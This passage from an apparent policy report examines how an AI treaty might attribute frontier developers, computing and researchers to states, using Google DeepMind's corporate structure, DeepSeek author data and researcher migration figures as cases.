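Statistics on international investment normally assign a share or bond to the country where the issuing company is resident. An American pension fund that buys shares in Alibaba therefore appears to be investing in the Cayman Islands.

In *Redrawing the Map of Global Capital Flows* (2021), Coppola, Maggiori, Neiman and Schreger reassigned securities issued in tax havens to the country of the issuer's ultimate parent. They used detailed records of investment funds' holdings to adjust each country's official totals. If a certain share of a country's fund investment in the Cayman Islands was in Chinese companies, they moved the same share of its official Cayman total to China.

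Alibaba's ultimate parent is a Cayman company, so counting Alibaba as Chinese also requires looking at where the business operates, much as under the headquarters test.

The corrections showed that official American figures had understated American investors' holdings in Chinese companies by nearly $600 billion. China's official figures had overstated its net creditor position, the amount by which its assets abroad exceed what it owes to foreigners, by about 50%, because its recorded liabilities omitted much of the large stakes that foreigners owned in Chinese companies through offshore parents.

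The economists did not replace the old statistics, which are still useful for other purposes, such as showing a Cayman regulator what securities local companies have issued. The Bank for International Settlements, which collects figures from central banks, has long published banking statistics both by the location of the bank's office and by the nationality of its parent. A treaty secretariat could also keep two sets of figures and use whichever suited each duty.

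### Ireland's national income

In July 2016 Ireland's Central Statistics Office announced that gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything produced in the country, had grown by 26.3% in 2015. Employment had grown by less than 3%. GDP rose so much mainly because a few multinationals had moved intangible assets, such as patents, to Irish subsidiaries. The office could not name the companies because its data are confidential, but most economists believe that Apple was responsible for much of the increase.

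The transfers affected GDP because an Irish company can own a design and pay a factory in China to make the product. If the Irish company owns the goods throughout, their sale counts as an Irish export even though they never enter Ireland. Much of the profit then becomes part of Irish GDP. Before the transfer, that profit would have been recorded in the accounts of the country where the design's owner was based.

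The usual remedy is gross national income, which subtracts profits that belong to foreign owners, but it did not solve the problem in Ireland. Part of the income from the assets only covered their depreciation, which gross measures do not deduct. Some foreign companies had also moved their head offices to Ireland while doing little real business there, and the profits they kept counted as Irish income even though their shareholders lived elsewhere.

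An expert group chaired by the governor of the country's central bank recommended a measure called modified gross national income, which Ireland's statistics office first published in 2017. It subtracts the profits of companies that moved their head offices to Ireland, along with depreciation on imported intellectual property and on aircraft owned by leasing companies. In the first figures for 2016, Irish GDP was about €276 billion and modified income was about €189 billion, almost a third less.

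The new measure did not change Ireland's international obligations. Member states' contributions to the European Union's budget depend largely on standard gross national income, so the companies' accounting decisions also increased what Ireland had to pay. Under a scoring treaty, a developer could similarly increase a state's obligations by moving assets there on paper, and a correction that only that state recognised would not reduce them.

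### Are model weights like patents?

A developer's most valuable intangible assets probably include its model weights, the numbers a model learns during training that determine how it behaves. Tern could sell its weights to a new subsidiary in a low-tax country and pay a fee to keep using them, without moving any researchers or chips. A metric that scored states by ownership of weights, or by the profits booked on them, would be as easy to distort as Irish GDP.

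Model weights resemble patents less when a metric measures the power to regulate. A patent is a legal right, and a copy of the document is worth nothing to someone who wants to use the invention without permission, whereas anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run them, whoever the legal owner is. Several countries can hold copies, and once a developer publishes the weights, the place of ownership hardly matters for control.

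Training also happens at a particular time and place. If Tern trained a model in S last year, a contract signed this year cannot change that, and the electricity bills and perhaps the chips would still be in S. A metric based on training computation is therefore harder to manipulate after the fact than one based on ownership. Tern could still train its next model in another country, but it would have to find a large amount of suitable hardware there.

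### Which totals depend on the rule

The choice of rule would matter most to countries that host foreign companies' data centres. The European Union and the United Arab Emirates have much higher totals by location than by nationality. If higher scores brought heavier duties, their governments would have reason to prefer counting by nationality, although counting by location would better reflect their power to inspect the machines.

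Counting by nationality instead of location raises the American and Chinese shares, but it is unclear by how much once size is taken into account. Estimates by location put the American share between about half of data centre capacity and three-quarters of cluster performance, and the 71% that Epoch AI attributes to five American companies falls within that range. These figures cover different equipment in different years, so the gaps between them do not measure the effect of switching from location to nationality. In the Oxford census, where both counts cover the same equipment, the switch more than triples the American share, but every region counts equally regardless of size.

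Counts of models would change less, because they already depend on the developer or its authors rather than on the place of training. Most leading developers have their management and main research teams in the same country. The exceptions can still change a country's total substantially, and a country with only one notable model could gain a dozen if a single large laboratory were counted towards it.

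## Which state should Google DeepMind count towards?

Google DeepMind develops Gemini, one of the leading families of AI models. Many of its researchers work in London, where DeepMind began in 2010, but the American company Alphabet owns it. Google DeepMind is like Tern in the earlier example, with the United Kingdom as P and the United States as Q and probably also S.

### The company and the laboratory

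The name "DeepMind" can refer to a company or a laboratory. DeepMind Technologies Limited is a British company dating from 23 September 2010, according to Companies House's *Company Overview for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED*. Google DeepMind is a laboratory within Google, not a separate company. Google formed it in April 2023 by merging DeepMind with Google Brain, a research team based in California.

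According to DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024, DeepMind Technologies belongs to another British company, DeepMind Holdings. Google LLC, an American company, is further up the chain of ownership, and Alphabet Inc. is at the top. DeepMind Technologies earns its money by doing research for other Alphabet companies, which paid it £1,325 million in 2024. It made a profit of £174 million after tax that year.

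DeepMind Technologies has very little of its own for a company with that much revenue. Other Alphabet companies employ its workforce, and its equipment and furniture were worth only £176,000. Its two directors were Kenneth Yi and Valentine Bohan. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and ran the laboratory at the time, was not on the board. According to the accounts, the 2023 merger "had no impact on the operations of the company", so anyone relying on British company filings could easily have missed how much the research organisation had changed.

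Gemini users have a contract with a different company, which under Google's terms of service is Google LLC in most countries, including the United Kingdom, and Google Ireland Limited in the European Economic Area and Switzerland. The European Commission's list of signatories to its code of practice for general-purpose AI gives the company's name as "Google", without specifying a legal entity.

### Who makes the decisions?

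Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for an undisclosed price, which Analytics India Magazine's *Google Turns Down DeepMind's Autonomy Bid* gives as $600 million. The founders reportedly tried to limit Google's power from the start. 9to5Google describes a contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, that was meant to stop Google from taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property on its own. An ethics board would have had sole control of any artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks) that DeepMind created.

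This account comes from a magazine report and an anonymous source, and DeepMind never revealed who sat on the board. If the agreement was as strong as described, a control test might have tied DeepMind's most dangerous technology to the board's members instead of Alphabet.

The founders later asked for a legal structure like that of a non-profit, arguing that powerful AI needed it. Google turned them down, ending years of negotiation in 2021. DeepMind merged with Google Brain two years later. *Google DeepMind*, the April 2023 announcement by Pichai and Hassabis, put Hassabis in charge of the combined laboratory, so it was still run from London, at least formally.

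This changed in August 2026, when Sundar Pichai and Demis Hassabis announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would become the laboratory's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over Gemini and frontier research, and reports to Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet. Nolan notes in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026) that the laboratory no longer has its own chief executive. Kavukcuoglu had moved to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, earlier in the year, according to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026). Sebastian Borgeaud, who leads an important AI coding project, also moved there from Britain.

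Nolan (2026) reports in *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* that several engineers said power had been moving slowly from London to Mountain View. Google disputed this, saying that London remains central and that the laboratory keeps its research autonomy. Hassabis is staying in London, and Alessi (2026) announced in *We're expanding our London home in King's Cross* that Google plans to buy 6 Pancras Square, one of its existing King's Cross offices.

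But decisions can be made in California even if the laboratory has a large London office. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports that Google was moving about 90 people who work on responsible AI from the laboratory to its global affairs organisation, despite staff concerns about the team's independence. Google could do this, and replace the laboratory's head, because the founders never got the legal separation they wanted.

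### Applying the tests

| Test | DeepMind Technologies, the company | Google DeepMind, the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Incorporation | United Kingdom | Not a company, but part of Google, which is American |
| Headquarters | United Kingdom, on paper | United States, at least since August 2026 |
| Ultimate parent | United States | United States |
| Votes | A British company directly, Alphabet at the top | United States |
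| Location of computing | Hardly any of its own | Probably mostly the United States |
| Location of staff | United Kingdom | United Kingdom, United States and elsewhere |

The result of the votes test depends on how far up the ownership chain one looks. Companies House's *Persons with significant control* lists DeepMind Holdings as the holder of at least 75% of the votes in DeepMind Technologies, with the right to appoint and remove its directors. At that level, the controller would be British. At the top of the chain, Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who are both American citizens, together held just over half of Alphabet's votes in 2025.

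The headquarters test is hard to apply to the laboratory because its leadership moved gradually. Hassabis was formally in charge until August 2026, but he told staff that Gemini had been in the hands of Kavukcuoglu and other leaders "for a while". If a metric had assigned the laboratory to the country where its head worked, Gemini's whole score would have moved from Britain to the United States in 2026, even if no chips had moved. The two governments could have disputed the date. The ultimate parent's headquarters is a more stable test, since Alphabet was in Mountain View throughout.

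Google's technical reports describe training Gemini across several data centres but do not name them. Google disclosed that it trained PaLM, an earlier language model, in Oklahoma. Most of its largest data centres are in the United States, so much of Gemini's training probably takes place there too.

DeepMind Technologies is very unlikely to train Gemini on its own premises. Its British accounts show that it used 7.4 million kilowatt-hours of electricity and heating in 2024, an average of about 845 kilowatts. An H100 chip needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so the company could have run only about 600 H100s even if it had used no energy for lights or heating. That is fewer than the 760 or so needed to reach the threshold in the American rule on remote access.

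Data on staff are also incomplete. Google does not publish DeepMind's staff numbers by country, though *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) puts the number in London at 1,200.

### Which unit should a metric score?

A metric could score the British company, the merged laboratory, the Gemini models or the whole Alphabet group, and this choice can matter more than the choice of test for assigning it to a state.

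Scoring DeepMind Technologies would assign the United Kingdom a developer with little or nothing to score. The company does not offer Gemini to the public and has no large computers. It records research costs as an expense rather than an asset, so its accounts do not show whether it owns any of the resulting technology. But since other Alphabet companies pay for the research, they probably own most of the results.

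Treating the merged laboratory as a single unit is closer to how people work, but its boundaries depend on Google's organisation chart. The August 2026 changes put the Gemini app and developer teams under Kavukcuoglu, and the responsible AI team was due to leave the laboratory a few weeks later. Google could make the laboratory look larger or smaller by moving teams, without changing anything that affects risk.

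Models are easier to define because each has a date, a provider and an amount of training computation, even if Google does not publish the amount. But thousands of people contribute to them. The technical report on Gemini 2.5 lists more than 3,000 authors, so under the AI Index's one-author rule, the United Kingdom should get credit for a whole model for each version of Gemini that Londoners work on.

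Choosing Alphabet would make the nationality clear but would include too much. Alphabet also owns Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company in London that Hassabis leads, and Google Cloud, which rents chips to other developers. Anthropic is one of Google Cloud's largest customers. If a metric counted all of Alphabet's chips towards Google and all of Anthropic's training towards Anthropic, it would count some computing twice.

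A treaty on dangerous training should probably score each model and base the model's corporate nationality on the developer's ultimate parent company. Google could not then change the result by moving a team or signing a new contract between subsidiaries.

### What the British government could do

The United Kingdom has full territorial jurisdiction over Google DeepMind's London offices. Parliament could require a licence for frontier AI research there, give inspectors access to them, or make it a crime to work in Britain on a model above a certain size. Any of these laws would affect Gemini, though Google might move the work to California in response. It is unclear how much the move would delay the next model.

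A dispute over trade unions shows that British law can already impose obligations on Google without its consent. Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Google rejected a request from two unions to represent DeepMind staff but agreed to talks through a state-backed conciliation service. If the talks failed, the unions could apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, a public body that can force an employer to recognise a union. By December the London staff were preparing to vote. The organisers want a right to refuse projects on ethical grounds, such as technology that would let armies automate killing.

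British officials would have to work out which company to address, because an order to DeepMind Technologies alone could miss the employer. The Central Arbitration Committee's *CAC Outcome* (2025) names Google UK Limited in an earlier case with the same unions, although that case may have involved other staff.

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers examine purchases that give someone control of a business or of certain assets, including technology. They can block a purchase, attach conditions or order the buyer to sell. In several sensitive fields, including AI, buyers of companies must notify the government first. In 2022 ministers used the Act to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision technology to a company in Beijing. The same year they ordered Nexperia, which was already Chinese-owned, to sell at least 86% of a chip factory in Wales.

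The Act would let ministers review a sale of DeepMind Technologies, and perhaps a transfer of its technology to another company. They cannot use it to undo the 2014 purchase, because it covers only deals made since 12 November 2020. It also doesn't give them power over a training run or a researcher who takes a job in Mountain View, since neither is an acquisition.

Competition law might reach further into the group. *Should we break up Google DeepMind*, an opinion piece, argues that British regulators could examine the 2023 merger even though Google already owned both teams. If they forced Google to sell DeepMind, the laboratory might become British under every test in the table except the location of computing. But regulators could order a sale only to remedy reduced competition, not merely because a model was dangerous.

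The United Kingdom can also set conditions for selling Gemini to British customers. In October 2025, its competition authority designated Google as having "strategic market status" in search, which lets the authority impose rules on Google's conduct, including on AI features in search results. This power comes from the size of the British market and would exist even if DeepMind had no London office. The European Union has similar power over Gemini through its AI Act. A metric that counted control over market access as power to regulate would therefore tie Google to every large economy.

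### What the American government could do

American authorities have power over the parent companies, the executives who run Gemini, and probably most of the computers. A US court can order Google LLC to hand over documents it controls, even if they are stored in London. In September 2025, the federal judge in the government's antitrust case over Google search barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute several products, including the Gemini app.

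The federal government has also briefly regulated training directly. In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial supplies for national defence, to require companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A risk metric based on a state's power to regulate should not have changed when he revoked it, because the United States could still regulate its developers.

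The US government has less power over Google DeepMind's office in King's Cross, London. It can tell Alphabet to close a project there, and Alphabet would almost certainly obey, but American inspectors could not enter the building without British permission. If a treaty required surprise inspections of research offices, the United Kingdom would have to carry them out or allow them.

### Voluntary testing

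The British government's AI Security Institute tests models from leading developers, including Google, under agreements rather than a law that compels them to cooperate. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and reportedly gave the institute access only afterwards. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking safety commitments it had made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Google was not fined, because the commitments were voluntary.

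Such agreements give officials useful information, and testers may persuade a company to fix a problem. They are poor evidence of jurisdiction, because the company can delay access or withdraw. Counting them towards a state's score could also penalise a government for negotiating early access to a foreign model, by giving it heavier duties than a government that never asked.

### How the databases handle it

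The AI Index includes DeepMind's work under Google, which has 12 notable models for 2025. The United Kingdom has one in total. The index may not count Gemini as American, however, because Epoch AI's underlying data might classify it as "Multinational". In its documentation, Epoch AI treats Google, Google Brain and Google DeepMind as separate organisations, but does not specify which country label Gemini gets.

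Unless the index counted some models towards more than one country, it must have assigned at least six of Google's 12 models to a named country, most likely the United States. The year's total was 95 models, so the national figures would add up to at most 83 if all 12 Google models were "Multinational" and left out of them. The published national figures add up to 89.

If the United States currently gets all 12, moving them to the United Kingdom would reduce the American total from 50 to 38 and raise the British total from 1 to 13. The United Kingdom would then rank third, ahead of South Korea with 5. That would overstate the British total, since some of the 12 may have little connection with London, but a total of 1 is also misleading for a country with such a large frontier laboratory.

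### American, British or both?

The case for counting Gemini as American is strongest if the score measures the power to stop training or the profit from it. American authorities have jurisdiction over the people who approve Gemini's training runs and probably over most of the chips. DeepMind Technologies made a profit of £174 million, compared with Alphabet's roughly $100 billion in 2024. DeepMind's profit partly reflects the prices that Alphabet companies charge each other, and the United Kingdom also benefits from wages and from DeepMind's £57 million tax charge. Even so, most of the income from Gemini goes to American companies.

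Counting Gemini as British makes more sense if the score measures contribution to capability. London researchers built AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, and the protein-structure system AlphaFold, and many still work on Gemini. But Google Brain also contributed a great deal, including the transformer, the design behind most language models, so the United Kingdom cannot reasonably claim all the credit. The case for counting Google DeepMind as British is also strong for duties tied to a workplace, such as protecting whistleblowers, securing offices against theft and admitting inspectors.

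Google DeepMind should count towards both the United States and the United Kingdom when a duty works better with two supervisors. A treaty could require both governments to report on the company, much as the seabed rules sometimes require two sponsoring states. The United States would be responsible for training and the United Kingdom for research in London. Assigning Gemini's entire score to the United Kingdom would be a mistake, because the British government might then have to stop a training run in Oklahoma.

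## Where do AI researchers train, and where do they work?

Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now runs Gemini, earned his first degree in Ankara and his doctorate in New York. He joined DeepMind in London in 2012 and moved to California in 2026. Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States could each claim some credit for his work. Anyone scoring states on their contribution to a developer's capability would have to settle claims like these for hundreds of people.

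### Four facts about a researcher

A researcher's "country" can mean nationality, the country of the first degree, the country of the doctorate or the country of the employer. Nationality is a legal status that can change. China does not recognise dual nationality, so a Chinese researcher who becomes an American citizen loses Chinese nationality under Chinese law. Analysts seldom know a researcher's nationality, because people list their universities online but not their nationality. They often use the country of the first degree instead, assuming that most people go to university where they grew up. This works reasonably well for large groups but would misclassify a Malaysian who took a first degree in Sydney as Australian.

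The doctorate is a better guide to where someone learned to do research, though many engineers at AI companies don't have one. The employer's country can mean either where the person works or where the employer has its headquarters. MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, which explains an older dataset of conference authors, records both. A Tencent researcher in the United States counts as American by place of work and Chinese by headquarters. A Google DeepMind researcher in London would likewise count as British by place of work and American by headquarters.

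Other sources combine facts such as birthplace, education and ancestry. CSET's *Voices of Innovation*, a survey of American AI researchers by a research centre at Georgetown University, groups "foreign-born or foreign-educated" people together. A 2025 ranking of the world's top 100 AI experts, reported by Asia Business Daily, counted 50 people as Chinese because they worked at institutions in China. It also noted that half of the 20 experts in the United States were originally from China or of Chinese descent. An American of Chinese descent may have no connection with China's universities, companies or government.

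### DeepSeek's authors

DeepSeek names the people who work on its models, so outsiders can try to trace their careers. For *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) searched OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research publications, for the 223 people named as authors on the company's first five papers. Each author's OpenAlex profile includes the institutions named on their papers. Zegart and Johnston found profiles for 211 people and affiliations for 201. The Hoover Institution, where Zegart works, published an update in June 2026 that added two more papers.

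| | April 2025 study | June 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only Chinese affiliations | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Any American affiliation | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |

In the first study, 31 of the 49 people had an American affiliation for only one year. Nine had one for five years or more, and only three of those nine still had one in 2025. At least 32 of the 49 were most recently in China. In the update, 70.3% of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China. Those who had spent longer in the United States were no more likely to have stayed there.

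Zegart and Johnston conclude that more than half of the researchers never left China to study or work. The data show only that OpenAlex lists no foreign institution for them. Someone who took a master's degree in Singapore but published nothing there would appear never to have left. An American affiliation may reflect an internship or one joint paper rather than a degree. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* goes further and describes DeepSeek's team as "entirely educated in China", which is hard to reconcile with 49 American affiliations.

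But some of those 49 may be mistakes. The American institutions in the study include a children's hospital, a cancer centre, the drug company Pfizer and Zero to Three, a charity for infants. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, is listed among the people who moved back and forth between China and the United States, although according to published biographies he studied at Zhejiang University and then worked in China. OpenAlex also gave 30 of the 201 authors a current affiliation outside China, even though they were named on papers from DeepSeek, which is based in Hangzhou. A few may have been visitors or have since left, but for many of them OpenAlex probably combined the records of different people with the same name. This happens easily because Chinese names written with different characters can have the same spelling in the Latin alphabet. Two of the people whose careers the study describes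 appear only as "B. Zhang" and "Y. Q. Wang".

Comparing the two studies also suggests that OpenAlex's records are unstable. Each study found 31 people who had worked on every DeepSeek paper it covered. The first study covered five papers and the second covered the same five plus two more, so these should be the same 31 people. In 2025, 14 of them had only Chinese affiliations, but in 2026 only ten did. It is unlikely that four of them took posts abroad while writing DeepSeek's papers, so OpenAlex probably changed its records.

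Missing affiliation data adds more uncertainty. The share of authors without a known affiliation rose from 10% in the first study to 24% in the update. The share with only Chinese affiliations would be 41% (145 of 356) if all 85 missing authors had worked abroad, and 65% (230 of 356) if none had.

The evidence is still good enough to show that DeepSeek recruits mainly from Chinese universities. Mixed-up names are likely to add foreign institutions to the records of people who never left China, which would make the team look more international than it is. Study abroad that led to no publications has the opposite effect, but it would have to be very common to change the conclusion.

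Evidence about other Chinese laboratories mostly concerns their leaders. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, describe the career of Yang Zhilin, who earned a first degree at Tsinghua University in Beijing and a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in Pittsburgh. Yang returned to China and in 2023 founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. Yan Junjie, the founder of MiniMax, earned a doctorate at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Founders may influence whom a company hires, but two founders' biographies are very weak evidence of where hundreds of employees trained.

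### Chinese graduates in the United States

Sheehan and Zhuang, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, also looked at movement in the other direction. Their sample was 675 researchers who had papers accepted in 2019 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of these, 100 had taken their first degree in China and were working or studying at American institutions. In 2025, 87 of those 100 were still at American institutions, ten were at Chinese ones and three were in other countries.

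Of the 87 who stayed, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors and six were doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers. More than half of the company employees were at seven large firms, including Google, Meta and Microsoft. The ten who went back to China included two founders, two leaders at large technology companies and five professors, so losing them could matter more than losing ten typical researchers.

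The Carnegie figures seem to contradict the Hoover update, which presents DeepSeek as evidence that American institutions train researchers who then leave. The difference comes mainly from how each study chose its sample. Sheehan and Zhuang followed people who were already in the United States. Zegart and Johnston traced the careers of people who had written papers for a Chinese company, so most of their sample was bound to be in China. A study of the companies and universities that employ Carnegie's ten returnees would find that all ten had gone home, even though 87 of the original 100 had stayed. The DeepSeek data can show how much of one company's staff has American experience, but not what share of Chinese researchers leave the United States.

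The Carnegie result fits older evidence. According to CSET, nine in ten Chinese nationals who completed AI doctorates in the United States stayed for at least five years after graduating, in data up to 2018. But neither source covers people who decided not to go to the United States in the first place, and their number may be growing. MacroPolo, a former research group at the Paulson Institute in Chicago, collected the 2019 NeurIPS sample and repeated the exercise in 2022:

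| Share of sampled NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | Nearly half |
| Working or studying at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% |
| Working or studying at American institutions | 59% | 42% |

American institutions nevertheless came to rely more on Chinese graduates. In 2019, 27% of the sampled researchers at American institutions had a first degree from China. By 2022 the figure was 38%, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. Both changes could happen at once because the number of Chinese graduates at the conference was growing so quickly. The 2022 figures are four years old and predate the rapid growth of Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot.

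A conference sample also differs from a laboratory's staff. It includes many academics who have never worked on a large model, and it misses engineers whose employers don't let them publish.

### Fewer arrivals

The newest figures on movement into the United States come from Zeki, a company that tracks AI specialists and whose data Stanford HAI used in the 2026 AI Index. Zeki looks for people who have contributed to AI research, data repositories or new models, and works out where they live from career histories on the open web and from commercial suppliers. It has identified 658,000 such people outside China. The index covers 21 countries and places 220,520 people in the United States, more than four times as many as in India, which comes second.

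According to Stanford HAI, the American net inflow (arrivals minus departures) fell from 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. Stanford HAI labels these figures 12-month rolling averages but does not specify the unit of time. They are probably people per month, because every country's 2025 figure is a whole number of twelfths, as an average of twelve monthly counts would be. On that reading, the United States gained about 3,900 people in 2022 and 312 in 2025, the latter being about 0.14% of the number already there.

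The index also reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year. Arrivals were therefore still at about 55% of their 2017 level a year earlier, so about half of the decline came in the last year. These figures count only arrivals and are not directly comparable with the fall in net inflow.

Some of that sudden fall may come from the way Zeki handles missing information. Stanford HAI explains that when someone's career history has no recent entry, Zeki assumes the person still lives in the last known country. Someone who moved from Toronto to Seattle in late 2025 would stay in the Canadian total until they updated their profile. Zeki has had several years to learn about moves made in 2022, but only a few months for those made in 2025. Recorded departures have also been falling, as they would if people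 were slow to report moves in either direction. American immigration policy may well have reduced arrivals too, but the size of the fall will remain uncertain until later editions revise the figures.

The bigger problem for a scoring treaty is that the data leave out China. The 2025 net flows of the 21 countries add up to almost exactly zero, which suggests that the figures mainly record moves between those countries. A researcher who leaves Google for Alibaba may therefore not appear as a departure. Tech.co's *US Is Starting to Suffer AI Talent Brain Drain* describes a broader Zeki report on about 800,000 people in 115 countries, which also excludes China. These figures cannot show whether researchers are moving from the United States to China, its main rival in AI.

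### What laboratories disclose about their staff

Neither source gives a breakdown for individual American or British laboratories. KrASIA reports that OpenAI, Google and Meta all have many Chinese employees working on AI, but gives no numbers. In June 2025, however, Meta named 11 researchers who were joining its new superintelligence laboratory. All 11 were reportedly immigrants, and seven were born in China. These were unusually prominent recruits, so they may not represent the rest of Meta's staff.

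American technology companies have published figures on their employees' race, but these don't show nationality. An employee listed as "Asian" could be a citizen of India, a Chinese doctoral graduate or someone from a family that has lived in California for a century.

There is even less information about British laboratories. The education of two Google DeepMind founders shows that backgrounds vary, but not by how much. Demis Hassabis studied at Cambridge and University College London, while Shane Legg took a first degree in New Zealand and a doctorate in Switzerland. Zeki counts 34,370 AI authors and inventors in the United Kingdom and reports a net inflow of 5.2 in 2025, or about 62 people over the year if the unit is monthly. The inflow was the second-highest of the 21 countries. However, these figures cover the whole British AI workforce and do not show who works on Gemini.

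### One team of 100

Suppose an American company owns a laboratory with 100 researchers, 80 in London and 20 in California. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible.

| Country | First degree | Doctorate | Place of work | Employer's headquarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 30 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| India | 15 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 20 | 33 | 80 | 0 |
| United States | 10 | 35 | 20 | 100 |
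| Other countries | 25 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| No doctorate | – | 8 | – | – |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

More of the team took their first degree in China than in any other country, but none of them work there. The United States ranks last of the four named countries by first degree and first by doctorate, and everyone on the team works for an employer headquartered there. Counting by nationality would give yet another result, since some of the 30 who graduated in China may have become British or American citizens.

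The totals also don't show whether the ten people with Chinese doctorates are among the 30 with Chinese first degrees, or how many people trained in both China and the United States. A metric that divided credit for a researcher's training among countries would need each person's full history.

If analysts could find biographies for only 80 of the 100 researchers, and 24 of those 80 took their first degree in China, they would report a Chinese share of 30%. The true share could be anywhere from 24%, if none of the other 20 did, to 44%, if all of them did. If a treaty increased a state's duties at 40%, the missing biographies could determine whether China's duties increased.

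### Which records could a treaty use?

The place of work is the most reliable of these facts. Employers need it for payroll and tax, and an inspector can compare the payroll with the people in the building. Remote workers complicate this a little, but their tax records should still show where they live.

Doctorates are the next easiest to check. Universities keep records of them, and many publish the theses. There is less public information about first degrees, though universities can confirm them and China has a national service for verifying qualifications. Employers usually ask for both when they hire someone. They also have to check whether new staff may legally work in the country, so they often know a person's citizenship at that point, but they may not learn about a later change.

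A treaty secretariat could ask each developer for a table like the one above and check a sample of personnel files, without publishing anyone's name. This would be far more accurate than searching for biographies online, but developers would have to cooperate and privacy law would have to allow access to the files. The secretariat would also need to define "researcher". DeepSeek's V3 paper has 197 authors, including 30 people who worked on data annotation and 17 in business and compliance. Counting them all equally would give a data annotator as much weight as someone who designed the model.

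Public datasets are good enough to track broad trends, such as the growing share of conference authors who studied in China, but not reliable enough to set a state's legal duties. The OpenAlex data on DeepSeek are especially weak for this purpose because the records of individual people may be wrong. Even a perfect catalogue would cover only the people a developer chose to name. DeepSeek's first paper listed 53 contributors separately without crediting them as authors, and 40 of them became authors of later papers. If author lists affected a state's duties, a developer could change those duties by publishing its next paper under the company's name alone.

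## Should a state's risk score include the researchers it trained or who hold its nationality?

A treaty would need a reason to include researchers' training or nationality in a state's risk score, even if it had complete records of every developer's staff. Suppose a Shanghai laboratory called Plover employs 200 researchers. Forty have doctorates from American universities, and the other 160 studied only in China. Four of the forty have since become American citizens, and everyone else is a Chinese citizen. A rule based on training would count 40 researchers towards the United States' score, a rule based on nationality would count four, and a rule based on the employer would count none.

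### The state that trained the researcher

American universities admitted the forty researchers, trained them and probably paid them stipends. The American government granted their visas and funded many of the laboratories. If states that help to create a risk should help to reduce it, this support seems to count as helping to create the risk, and the government could have withheld it.

How much an American doctorate helped Plover depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose one of the forty speeds up Plover's next model by ten weeks, but the best candidate with a Chinese doctorate would have sped it up by nine. The American doctorate then made a difference of one week. The same comparison applies to the university's decision to admit the student, because someone Carnegie Mellon turned away might have learned much the same things at Toronto or Tsinghua.

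This argument has limits. Plover could probably replace any one of the forty, but it might run out of good candidates if all of them left at once, so their combined contribution could be much larger than the sum of forty small ones. A few people, especially founders and those who lead training runs, are also very hard to replace, but a count of doctorates gives them the same weight as everyone else.

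The methods a researcher learns in training also go out of date. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, the best method of five years ago needs about 180 times as much computing power as today's best to achieve the same performance (2^(60/8) ≈ 181). Someone who left an American university in 2019 and still used only the methods learned there would be of little use to Plover. But a good doctorate also teaches people to design experiments and recognise misleading results, and those skills last. A metric could count researchers less towards the score of the state that trained them with each year since graduation, though nobody has measured how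 quickly their weight should fall.

Whether a researcher's training contributes to AI risk also depends on the job the researcher chooses. Under Article 16 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state that assists another state's wrongful act is responsible only if it knows the circumstances of the act. A university that teaches machine learning rarely knows whether a student will work on medical imaging, advertising or a frontier model.

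Supporters of the rule could reply that some training is much more specific. In December 2006, UN Security Council Resolution 1737 called on states to prevent specialised teaching of Iranian nationals in subjects that would contribute to Iran's sensitive nuclear work. That is a fair precedent for a treaty clause against training the staff of a known illegal project. But such a clause would be a prohibition that a state either obeys or breaks, so it would not need a score.

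### Does know-how travel with people?

The training rule also assumes that researchers carry knowledge their employers could not easily get otherwise. The classic evidence comes from nuclear weapons. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) asked whether documents alone are enough to build a bomb. They distinguished explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, from tacit knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, which people have to learn by practice or from someone who already has it.

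MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996) reprints three kinds of evidence in full. The first is the history of Los Alamos, the American laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, its future director, thought about six people could solve the theoretical problems. Within three years the laboratory had a technical staff of around 3,000, largely because practical tasks such as casting explosives proved difficult.

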